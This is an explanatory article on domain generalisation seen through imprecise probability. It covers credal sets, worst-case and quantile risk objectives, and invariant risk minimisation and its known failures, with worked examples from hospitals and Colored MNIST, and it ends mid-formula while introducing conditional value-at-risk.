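# Imprecise probability in domain generalisation and robust learning

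## Learning from several domains and reasoning with sets of probabilities

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on sources absent from the training data. Imprecise probability is a family of theories that describe uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, or with upper and lower bounds, instead of a single distribution. Two papers from 2024, written at about the same time, combined the two subjects. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to train a model without deciding in advance how cautious it should be. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) derived limits on a model's error that hold across a set of distributions. Both papers address the problem that a model may be used on data that follows a different distribution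 from its training data.

### Risk and the assumption of a single distribution

Supervised learning means fitting a function to labelled examples. For example, a hospital might want software to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. An input x is an X-ray, the label y records whether the patient had pneumonia, and a model f maps each x to a predicted label. The engineer picks f from a set of candidate functions called the hypothesis class, such as all the functions one neural network can compute with different weights. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

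If P is the probability distribution that the hospital's patients follow, the risk of f is its expected loss under P:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the pair (X, Y) follows P.

With zero-one loss the risk is just the error rate: a risk of 0.10 means one wrong diagnosis in ten.

The engineer cannot compute this number because nobody knows P, but can estimate it with the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a training set of n labelled X-rays. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk. In practice, ERM often includes a penalty on complicated functions, as in Singh and colleagues' version, so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the sample.

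ERM rests on the assumption that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or IID). Under that assumption, and for hypothesis classes that are not too rich, the gap between empirical risk and true risk becomes small for all candidate models at once as n grows, with high probability. The model that does best on the sample is then close to the best one available. This guarantee applies only to P, so it does not cover a second hospital with older scanners and sicker patients.

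### Several hospitals, and one that nobody has seen

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Singh and colleagues give the example of an engineer who builds diagnostic software from the records of European hospitals but does not know whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere. If the records come from d hospitals, the engineer has samples from d distributions P₁, …, P_d, and any model f has a risk under each of them. The list of these risks is the risk profile of f.

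Caprio and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation from the closely related problem of domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, the engineer adapts a model to particular target domains, usually using some data from them, even if only unlabelled X-rays. In domain generalisation, the target domain is unavailable during training. They add that adaptation presupposes a relation between the source domains and the target. Generalisation needs some relation too, since records from European hospitals would be no use for predicting outcomes at a hospital that had nothing in common with them. The practical difference is what the engineer can see of the target domain before the model goes into use.

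Learning from several domains involves two kinds of uncertainty, and more data from the same domain reduces only one of them. The first, which Singh and colleagues call data uncertainty, comes from finite samples. If a model's true error rate in hospital 1 is 0.10, an estimate from 100 independent patients has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 has a standard error of 0.3 points. The second, which they call generalisation uncertainty, is ignorance of the deployment domain, which may differ because of nature (another hospital, another year) or because people manipulate the inputs. Ten million more records from hospital 1 would determine the model's error rate there to several decimal places but would not reduce the uncertainty about its error rate in an unknown hospital.

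More samples from the same domains cannot reduce generalisation uncertainty. Singh and colleagues say more broadly that collecting additional data cannot reduce it, but records from a new hospital can show that the range of possible hospitals is wider than the engineer had supposed, or give some reason to think it is not.

### Credal sets and bounds on expectations

The standard treatment of imprecise probability is Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* summarises it and explains its central idea through betting. A game-show finalist draws a ball from an urn and receives 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. If he knew that the urn held five green balls, four red and one black, the draw would be worth 7,000 euros to him, whether he was buying or selling it. If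 he knows only that there are no black balls, the most he can pay without fear of loss is 5,000 euros, since every ball might be red. This is his lower expectation for the draw. His upper expectation is 10,000 euros, the least he should sell it for, since every ball might be green. Between these prices he has no reason to buy or sell.

Walley's main demand on such prices is coherence. Acceptable bets must never add up to a certain loss, and they must not together imply a better price for some bet than the price the person has stated. A theorem shows that prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expectations over some set of probability distributions. Each coherent system of prices for all possible bets corresponds to one closed and convex set, called a credal set. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its own boundary. Miranda (2025),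 in the lecture *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, applies the name "credal set" to any set of probability measures and remarks that the set is usually but not always convex, whereas Caprio and colleagues require it to be closed and convex.

For a credal set K and any quantity Z, then:

- lower expectation of Z = the smallest value of E[Z] over all P in K;
- upper expectation of Z = the largest value of E[Z] over all P in K.

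The upper and lower expectations determine each other, because the upper expectation of Z is minus the lower expectation of −Z. When Z is a loss, the upper expectation is the worst-case expected loss.

In machine learning, it is more natural to assume that the deployment hospital has one true distribution and that K contains the candidates the engineer cannot rule out. This reading, familiar from Bayesian sensitivity analysis, does not require betting. Miranda notes that it supports the same inferences as the betting prices do, at least before anyone conditions on new observations.

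Bounds on expectations can keep information that bounds on the more familiar probabilities of events lose. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, illustrates this with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgements form a triangle. At its first corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss is impossible. At the second, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each, and at the third all three results are equally likely. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has expectation 0, 1/4 and 0 at these corners, so its lower expectation is 0 and the bet is at worst fair. If we keep only the highest and lowest probability of each outcome,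 we no longer require a win to be at least as likely as a draw. The set of distributions grows to one with five corners, and the bet's lower expectation falls to −1/6. Comparing two models has the same form as this bet, because it concerns the difference between their losses, so bounds on single events can lose information that the comparison needs.

In each of these calculations it was enough to look at the corners. A corner, or extreme point, is a member of the set that is not a mixture of other members. To see why corners suffice, take the convex hull of three domains, which is the set of all mixtures

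P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃,

where the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. Such a mixture could describe a hospital whose patients are a blend of those seen in the three training hospitals. Expectation is linear in P, so the risk of f under the mixture is

R(f, P) = w₁R₁(f) + w₂R₂(f) + w₃R₃(f),

where R₁(f) is short for the risk of f under P₁, and so on. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term or fall below its smallest. The upper expectation of the loss over the whole hull therefore equals the largest of the three domain risks, and the lower expectation equals the smallest. The hull contains infinitely many distributions, yet three numbers settle both bounds. The shortcut depends on linearity and fails for some other quantities. The variance of the loss, for instance, can be largest at a mixture somewhere inside the hull.

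Walley also concludes that a set of distributions and its convex hull yield the same lower expectations and the same preferences between bets. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result either always matches the first or always differs from it. A person who knows that one of these two mechanisms applies and a person who knows nothing about how the tosses interact should accept the same bets. So an engineer who believes that the next hospital will resemble exactly one of the three training hospitals and another who allows for any mixture of them will agree on every comparison between two models.

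### Two models and three hospitals

Suppose an engineer has trained two models, f and g, on records from three hospitals, and they have the following error rates. The figures are invented.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.207 | 0.40 |
| g | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.220 | 0.24 |

Model f has the lower average risk, and g has the lower risk in the worst hospital. To compare them under every mixture at once, subtract one profile from the other. The difference, f minus g, is −0.10 in hospital 1, −0.10 in hospital 2 and +0.16 in hospital 3. Under a mixture with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ it comes to

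R(f, P) − R(g, P) = −0.10(w₁ + w₂) + 0.16w₃ = −0.10 + 0.26w₃.

This is negative when w₃ is below about 0.385, which means that f makes fewer mistakes if less than about 38.5 per cent of the new hospital's patients are like those of hospital 3. Above that share it is positive, and g makes fewer. The expected difference ranges from −0.10 to +0.16 over the credal set, so neither model is at least as good as the other throughout it.

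Singh and colleagues state the general rule that, given a credal set, f is at least as good as g if and only if the risk of f is no higher than the risk of g under every distribution in the set. For the hull of the training domains, the argument about corners means we only need to check that f is no worse than g in each domain. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. A model with risks (0.22, 0.24, 0.26) ranks below g because its risk is higher in all three hospitals, but f and g are unranked. More records from the three hospitals would make the six error rates in the table more precise, but would not rank f against g.

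Averaging with equal weights does rank f and g, but Singh and colleagues, following Walley, object that a uniform distribution expresses a definite belief that the possibilities are equally likely, so it cannot represent knowing nothing about the next hospital. The example supports their objection. Suppose hospital 3 keeps its records in two departments with identical patients, and the engineer enters them as two domains. The average over four domains is then 0.255 for f and 0.225 for g, which reverses the ranking even though the patients and models are the same. The convex hull does not change. Pooling all the records and applying ERM has the same problem as averaging, because pooling weights each hospital by the number of records it supplied. If hospital 3 contributed half the records, g would have the lower pooled risk.

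Theories of imprecise probability offer several rules for choosing where a partial order gives out. In the 2025 lecture Miranda names four:

- Maximality keeps every model that no rival beats across the whole credal set.
- E-admissibility keeps a model only if it is the best of all the candidates under at least one distribution in the set.
- Interval dominance discards a model only if its lowest risk exceeds some rival's highest.
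- Maximin, which for losses means taking the model with the smallest upper expectation, chooses g.

Every rule except maximin keeps both f and g, but the rules can disagree about further candidates. Suppose a third model, h, has risks (0.17, 0.19, 0.33). It has a lower risk than f in hospital 3 and a lower risk than g in the other two, so maximality keeps it. But when the hospitals are weighted, h has a lower risk than f only if w₃ exceeds 0.5, and a lower risk than g only if w₃ is under 0.25. Both can't hold at once, so h is never the best of the three and E-admissibility removes it.

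Walley's point about convex hulls concerns comparisons of two options at a time and does not extend to E-admissibility. If a model with risks (0.14, 0.16, 0.30) replaces h, it does not have the lowest risk in any single hospital, but with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 its risk is 0.210, against 0.222 for g and 0.226 for f. An engineer would therefore discard the model if she considered only the three hospitals, but keep it if she also considered their mixtures.

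### Fixing a criterion, deferring the choice, reporting the set

Someone still has to choose between f and g. In most of the literature on domain generalisation, the learner (the party that trains the model) fixes a criterion beforehand. The criterion may be the average risk, the largest risk over a stated set of distributions, which is the target of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), or a requirement that the model rely on features whose link to the label is stable across domains. Singh and colleagues call these approaches precise learning. Once the learner has a single score for every model, any two models can be compared and training can proceed as usual. The drawback is that the engineer's attitude to risk is then built into the software. A doctor whose patients closely resemble those of hospital 1 would do better with f, but will receive g if the engineer trained for the worst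 case.

Singh and colleagues would rather leave the choice to the operator, whoever uses the model, which in their example is the doctor. They train one model that takes two inputs, the X-ray and a number for how averse to risk the operator is, which the operator sets at deployment. They concede that this assumes operators can put a number on their own preferences, and that training for a continuum of risk attitudes takes more computation than training for one.

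The remaining option is to report the whole set without choosing from it. Credal decision trees and imprecise Bayesian neural networks, which Singh and colleagues cite as precedents, do this for individual predictions, so a patient's result may be a range of probabilities for pneumonia. Caprio and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's overall performance, with error bounds that are guaranteed to hold if the true distribution is in the credal set. Reporting a range avoids a commitment that the data do not support, but the range can be too wide to act on. For f, the error rate ranges from 0.10 to 0.40, and the hospital still has to decide whether to install it.

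## Methods that fix one training goal: average risk, worst-case risk or invariance

Precise learners differ in the criterion they fix, and a small artificial dataset called Colored MNIST makes the differences easy to see. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built it from a standard collection of handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The task is to separate low digits (0 to 4, label 0) from high digits (5 to 9, label 1). Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Red goes with label 1 and green with label 0 in 80 per cent of the images in one training domain, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test domain.

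| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Judge by shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The colour rule is better than the shape rule in both training domains, and so under every mixture of them, but it fails badly in the test domain. An engineer who sees only the training columns needs another reason to choose the shape rule.

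### Averaging over domains

Pooled ERM would select the colour rule, whose average training error is 0.15 against 0.25. But pooling is sensible for many problems, some of which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss in the dialogue that ends their paper. If some model in the hypothesis class makes no errors in any domain, it also has the lowest possible pooled risk, so minimising pooled risk is the right objective, though ERM may need data from many domains. Pooling also suits photographs that people label by looking at them, because the link between image and label is often the same everywhere. X-rays labelled by biopsy are harder, because the label is not derived from the image and the relation between them may change from one hospital to the next.

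Averaging also has a probabilistic justification if domains are themselves random. Suppose some process draws a hospital's distribution P from a distribution Q over possible hospitals, and then draws patients from P. The learner's aim is then

min over f of E[R(f, P)], where P follows Q.

The training hospitals are a sample from Q, just as the patients are a sample from P, so a low average risk over many training hospitals is evidence of a low average risk over future ones. The relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. Model f from the earlier example has an average error rate of 0.207 over three hospitals, but that average has a standard error of about 0.10 as an estimate for hospitals in general.

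Singh and colleagues associate this view of domains with Blanchard and colleagues (2017), whose method does more than average the risk across domains. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard and colleagues assume that the distribution of a domain's inputs carries information about how its labels relate to those inputs. Their model therefore takes both the input x and a sample of unlabelled inputs from the same domain. They show that the error of their kernel-based procedure approaches the best possible as the number of domains and the size of the sample from each domain grow, including the unlabelled sample from the test domain.

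In Colored MNIST, such information could be the share of images in which colour and shape agree (a red high digit or a green low one). This share is 65 per cent in the first training domain, 70 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the test domain. Measuring it requires no labels. With many training domains, a model could learn how this share relates to the meaning of colour, and then use colour correctly even where that meaning is reversed. Two training domains are far too few to learn the relation. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places the approach between domain adaptation and domain generalisation, because it needs unlabelled data from the new domain, and notes that earlier work had not settled when it helps or how to detect its failures.

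### Guarding against the worst case

For a set U of distributions, the DRO objective is

min over f of max over Q in U of R(f, Q).

For the best-known choice of U, Singh and colleagues cite a review by Rahimian and Mehrotra, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). U is a ball that contains every distribution within a distance ε of the training sample. The attraction is that the engineer needs no domain labels and no theory of how hospitals differ, only a measure of distance and a radius. If the measure is the chi-squared divergence and the ball is small, the inner maximum has a simple form:

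largest risk = average loss + √(ε × variance of the loss).

For example, if a model's error rate is 0.10, its zero-one loss has standard deviation 0.3. With ε = 0.01, its worst-case risk is 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13. The distribution that attains this value gives each misclassified example 1.3 times its original weight and slightly reduces the weight of the rest.

The same calculation shows that, with zero-one loss, the model with the higher error rate also has the higher worst-case risk. DRO over such a ball therefore ranks models as ERM does, however large the ball is. On Colored MNIST, a large enough ball contains the test domain, but it also contains distributions that put extra weight on the shape rule's mistakes, so the colour rule's worst-case risk never exceeds the shape rule's. Engineers train with smoother losses, which can change the ranking, but a ball alone gives no information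 about which shifts are likely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, add that very small balls act as a mild regulariser, while large ones can produce models that guard against implausible distributions.

Their alternative, group DRO, restricts U to mixtures of m groups that the engineer specifies beforehand. By the earlier argument about corners, the objective becomes

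min over f of max{R₁(f), …, R_m(f)}.

To train a neural network on this objective, Sagawa and colleagues keep a list of group weights q₁, …, q_m next to the network's own weights θ. The group weights start out equal. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the group weights so that they sum to 1.
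3. Move θ in the direction that reduces the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so their examples have more influence on the network. If we held the three hospital risks of model f fixed at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, set η to 1 and updated all three weights in each round, hospital 3 would have a weight of 0.40 after one round and 0.90 after ten. In training, θ changes too, so the loss in hospital 3 should fall and other hospitals can regain weight. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the successive models approaches the best worst-case risk, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

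For convex losses, under mild conditions, there are fixed group weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. But the engineer cannot simply set these weights in advance, because finding them means solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights lead to a model with a worst loss of 1.

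Large networks can fit every training example, so all group losses are close to zero and a model that is optimal for the average is also optimal for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO then often did no better than ERM on the worst group at test time. It did much better once they prevented a perfect fit, with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. They also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because small groups tend to have a wider gap between training and test error. The theoretical advantage of worst-case training over pooling therefore depends on a trade-off in the training data, where fitting one group better means fitting another worse.

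The choice of groups matters even more. If the groups are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, group DRO selects colour, because the colour rule's largest error is 0.20 and the shape rule's is 0.25. If the engineer instead forms four groups from the combinations of colour and label, the colour rule is wrong on every green image with label 1 and every red image with label 0. Its worst-group error is therefore 1, while the shape rule's error is 0.25 in all four groups, so group DRO selects shape. Sagawa and colleagues form their groups this way, using an attribute they already suspect of being misleading. This works well, but the engineer has to know that colour is the problem.

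### Keeping what is stable across domains

Invariance methods try to find the misleading feature by comparing domains. In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) look for a transformation that makes the distribution of inputs as similar as possible across domains while preserving the relation between input and label. They show that reducing the difference between domains improves the expected performance of classifiers on new domains. For example, if one scanner produces brighter images than another for no medical reason, removing brightness seems clearly useful.

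However, similar feature distributions do not guarantee a stable relation to the label. On Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every domain, so colour passes a test that compares only how often each colour occurs. Requiring similar distributions can also exclude useful features. If 10 per cent of patients in one hospital have pneumonia and 40 per cent in another, any feature that detects pneumonia well must have a different distribution in the two hospitals. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions that this family of methods is popular but has been criticised.

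Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, aims instead for a stable relation between features and label. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. Training minimises the sum of the model's risks in the training domains, subject to the condition that the same w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every one of them. With squared or logarithmic loss, this condition means that the expected label given the features is the same in all these domains.

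Colour fails this condition. A red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in the first training domain and 0.9 in the second, so the best prediction from colour differs between them. By contrast, a high digit has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both. The choice of loss function matters because under zero-one loss the best answer for a red image is 1 in both domains, and this difference would go unnoticed.

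The exact condition is hard to impose, because checking it requires a separate optimisation in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty. They absorb the classifier into Φ, multiply the model's output by a number w, and ask how the risk would change if w moved slightly away from 1:

min over Φ of Σ [R_e(Φ) + γ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1)²],

where the sum runs over the training domains e and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of zero means that rescaling the output would not help in that domain. They call this version IRMv1.

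With labels of −1 and +1 and squared loss, the best colour-only model for the pooled data predicts +0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. The best value would be 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second. The slope is therefore +0.14 in the first domain, where the model is overconfident, and −0.14 in the second, where it is underconfident. The best model that uses only shape predicts +0.5 or −0.5, and both its slopes are zero. Its summed loss is higher, at 1.50 against 1.02, but once γ exceeds about 12, the penalty on the colour model outweighs the difference.

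The model that IRM selects is then less accurate on all the data the engineer has, and would be less accurate in any future domain that resembles the training domains. If colour continued to match the label 85 per cent of the time, judging by shape would be ten percentage points less accurate than judging by colour. The shape rule is the better choice only where colour agrees with the label in fewer than 75 per cent of images, as in the test domain, where IRM reached much higher accuracy than ERM. The case for discarding colour therefore rests on a belief that the variation between the training domains may grow or reverse.

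Arjovsky and colleagues connect this belief to causation. Suppose that all domains share one causal system and differ through interventions, which may change anything except how the expected label depends on its direct causes. Then a predictor is invariant across all such domains exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes, and it also has the lowest worst-case risk over them. They prove that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if the data and the model are linear, the noise is independent of the stable features, and the training domains are diverse enough. With d input dimensions and a representation that keeps r independent directions (rank r), their condition requires more than d − r + d/r domains. For ten inputs, that means more than seven domains at rank 5 and more than nineteen at rank 1. They could not prove a similar result for the non-linear case,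 although two or three domains were often enough in their experiments.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare risks directly and do not separate features from classifier. One version, MM-REx, takes the worst case over mixtures of the training distributions but allows negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. This extends the set of distributions beyond the convex hull of the training distributions. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's error is 0.20 in the first training domain and 0.10 in the second. Weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which is the rule's error in the test domain. The test distribution is exactly this combination of the training distributions. In general, negative weights can produce negative "probabilities" that describe no possible domain, so the extended set is partly a mathematical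 device.

Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable and more effective:

min over f of Σ R_e(f) + β × variance of R₁(f), …, R_d(f).

Setting β to zero gives the sum of the domain risks, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal. In terms of error rates, the colour rule has a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a sum of 0.50 and no variance, so the shape rule has the lower objective when β exceeds 80. V-REx may equalise the risks partly by raising the risk in the easiest domain, which is normally undesirable but here stops the model from using colour.

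For linear causal systems, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the direct causes of the label if the domains include three different interventions on each input. For any other model to have equal risks, the values set by the interventions would have to solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, so a third intervention rules the model out. The result assumes that the label is equally predictable for all inputs.

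That assumption often fails in medicine. Suppose careful labelling of X-rays in hospital A makes the lowest possible error rate 0.05, while careless labelling in hospital B makes it 0.20. V-REx would penalise the gap and could push the error in hospital A towards 0.20 without improving hospital B. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx, their method, performs poorly when noise differs in this way. IRM copes better because more noise does not change the expected label for given features. V-REx is more useful when the mix of inputs changes between domains but the link from input to label stays the same. All the input features then satisfy IRM's condition, so IRM has nothing to discard, whereas V-REx still puts more weight on the domains where the model does badly.

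### A quantile between the average and the worst case

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, consider the average too fragile and the worst case too conservative. Like Blanchard and colleagues, they assume that training and test domains come from one distribution Q over domains. Each model then has a distribution of risks, and quantile risk minimisation (QRM) chooses the model with the lowest α-quantile:

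min over f of the smallest t such that R(f, P) ≤ t with probability at least α, where P follows Q.

With α = 0.9, the model should have a risk of at most t in nine out of ten domains, and training makes t as small as possible. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with probability zero, and setting it to 0.5 gives the median risk.

In the earlier example, model f has risks 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 in the three hospitals, and model g has risks 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. If the hospitals are equally likely, f has the lower α-quantile of risk for any α up to two thirds, where its quantile is at most 0.12. Above two thirds, g has the lower quantile, at 0.24 against 0.40 for f. A quantile ignores the size of the risks above it, so at α = 0.6 f would still be preferred if its error rate in hospital 3 were 0.90. Conditional value-at-risk averages over the worst domains instead, which better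 suits someone who cares about the size of rare failures.

With only a few training domains, the raw quantiles give little information about the tail, so Eastwood and colleagues smooth the training risks. They replace each risk with a small bell curve and add the curves up (kernel density estimation), then minimise the α-quantile of the smoothed distribution. Its tail extends beyond the largest training risk, so the method allows for future domains that are worse than any in the data. How far the tail extends depends on the width of the curves, which the engineer sets by a rule of thumb.

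If we fit a single normal distribution to the risks instead, the quantile is the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with α. This makes QRM similar to V-REx. It is even more similar to *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020), which uses the square root of the variance as its penalty. Xie, Ye and colleagues introduced this penalty because they thought V-REx lacked theoretical support. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule has an average training risk of 0.15 and a sample standard deviation of 0.071. Its fitted quantile passes 0.25 when α exceeds about 0.92, and above that value QRM selects shape. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, as α approaches 1, the method finds the model with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every domain, provided such a model exists. In a linear model, this is the causal predictor under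 further conditions, including that the causal predictor has equal risk in every domain.

The parameter α has a clear meaning, whereas the penalty weights in IRM and V-REx have none outside the training procedure. Eastwood and colleagues give a bound showing that, with enough domains and enough examples in each, the estimated quantile is close to the true quantile at a slightly lower level, for all models at once. More examples per domain reduce the error in the risks, but reducing the error in the level requires more domains. They acknowledge that with few domains α still controls caution but no longer has a precise interpretation. Colored MNIST has only two domains, so α = 0.92 does not amount to a 92 per cent guarantee there. A deployment domain may also not be a draw from Q, and Eastwood and colleagues suspect that the test domains in one of their benchmarks were not. *Algorithms for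 Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still presents the same formulation and defends it on the ground that no model can generalise to arbitrary domains.

### When invariant training fails

The most damaging theoretical results concern how many domains invariant training needs. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the label generates two groups of normally distributed hidden features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while the d_E environmental features relate to it in a way that varies by domain. The observed input is a function of all these features that loses no information. To study the objective separately from sampling error, they assume unlimited data from each domain.

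When that function is linear, they show that if the number of training domains exceeds d_E, the solution to the IRM objective uses only invariant features and has the best possible worst-case risk. With d_E or fewer domains, the solution relies on environmental features, and there is a predictor that uses only environmental features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

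For example, suppose the training data are X-rays from two hospitals, with two irrelevant features, image brightness and the size of a printed marker, each with noise of variance 1. Write y = +1 for patients with pneumonia and y = −1 for the others, in equal numbers. The features average y and 2y in hospital A, and 2y and y in hospital B. Each feature's relation to the label therefore differs between the hospitals, but their sum has an average of 3y and a variance of 2 in both, so its relation to the label is the same. A predictor based on the sum misclassifies about 2 per cent of patients in A and B, but about 92 per cent in a third hospital where both features average −y.

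To look invariant, a combination of environmental features must satisfy one equation per domain, and it has d_E coefficients to adjust. A solution normally exists if there are no more domains than coefficients. In this example, a third training hospital would have shown that the sum is not invariant, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic problems to have many more environmental features than domains. Benchmarks with four or six domains, such as those Eastwood and colleagues used, probably have far too few to rule out such combinations.

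The problem also affects non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant one wherever training data are likely to fall, and like ordinary ERM almost everywhere else. Training data rarely fall where it behaves like ERM, so its penalty is close to zero. In a test domain far enough from the training domains, it does no better than ERM, and if the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This existence result shows that the IRM objective cannot exclude such a predictor, but not how often training would find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their results to related objectives, including the variance penalty of V-REx.

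IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, has another weakness. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that a penalty based on a linear classifier can be zero for predictors that are not invariant, and Kamath and colleagues took up the problem in their critique, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). Suppose the coloured digits are changed so that shape indicates the correct label 90 per cent of the time instead of 75, while the colours stay as they were. One possible model always predicts the class indicated by shape, with an output of size 0.956 when colour indicates the same class and 0.294 when it does not. With squared loss, its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both training domains and in the test domain. Yet the model uses colour, and the expected label for a given output changes from domain to domain, so it fails the full IRM condition. Its training losses are 0.24 and 0.30, compared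 with 0.36 for the best model that uses shape alone, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than the shape model's for every value of γ. In the test domain its loss rises to 0.76, while the shape model's remains 0.36. This failure depends on the numbers. When shape is right 75 per cent of the time, as in the original dataset, no model of this type that treats the two classes symmetrically has zero penalty.

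Singh and colleagues cite papers by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues for the point that identifying invariant properties takes large samples. This needs qualifying for Rosenfeld and colleagues, who assume unlimited samples and whose theorem is about having too few domains.

The main guarantee for IRM covers only linear models, so *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) takes a causal approach to the non-linear case. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM and compares the two under different optimisers. With one optimiser, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on every classification task, in training and in testing. That is the logarithm of 2, the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability for every image. Such a model has zero penalty because it uses no features, so the optimiser had apparently satisfied the constraint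 without learning anything useful. IRMv1 did better with another optimiser, but the twin had lower test losses under both. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the invariance principle to learning features without labels. None of these methods removes the difficulty that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified for the linear case, because a combination of features that is stable in every training domain passes any test of stability on those domains.

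Invariant training therefore provably outperforms pooling when some correlations reverse or vanish at deployment, the stable relation is linear, and the training domains are numerous and varied enough to expose every unstable combination. Without that variety, pooling is hard to improve on even in theory. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a separate 2021 proof that, in a linear setting, ERM remains optimal both for mixtures of the training domains and for domains beyond them, and that the second problem is exponentially harder.

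## Leaving the attitude to risk open until deployment: imprecise risk optimisation

Singh and colleagues use the imprecise risk optimisation (IRO) algorithm to train a single model whose operator sets the level of risk aversion, λ, at deployment.

### Why the engineer may not know how cautious to be

Learning theory usually treats the person who trains a model and the person who uses it as the same person. This does no harm under the IID assumption, because both want a low expected loss on the same distribution. Once the deployment domain may differ from the training domains, they can want different things. Singh and colleagues describe an "institutional separation" between the two. For example, an engineer at a software company may train a model for a doctor whose hospital has not yet bought the software, so consulting the doctor is slow, expensive or impossible. Doctors can also change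 their minds after the model is trained, and two doctors who share the software can disagree.

People who choose differently between models f and g need not disagree about facts. The choice is partly a value judgement about how many extra mistakes in ordinary hospitals are worth accepting to avoid a disaster in an unusual one, and Singh and colleagues think the doctor should make it. In the talk *Imprecise Generalisation* (2025), Muandet divides the engineer's usual work into choosing which distribution matters and then learning from data. He wants to hand the first task to the operator, and he sees a similar division of labour in foundation models, which are pre-trained and then fine-tuned.

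An engineer could also train and deliver a separate model for each of, say, eleven levels of caution. This is sensible for small models, but it multiplies the training time and storage needed. Singh and colleagues want a single model that covers every level, including those between the eleven.

### Conditional value-at-risk

The level of caution needs a precise meaning. Singh and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here is the mean of the worst 1 − λ fraction of domain risks. For d training domains and λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, the standard formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev is

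CVaR_λ(f) = min over t of { t + Σ max(R_i(f) − t, 0) / (d(1 − λ)) },

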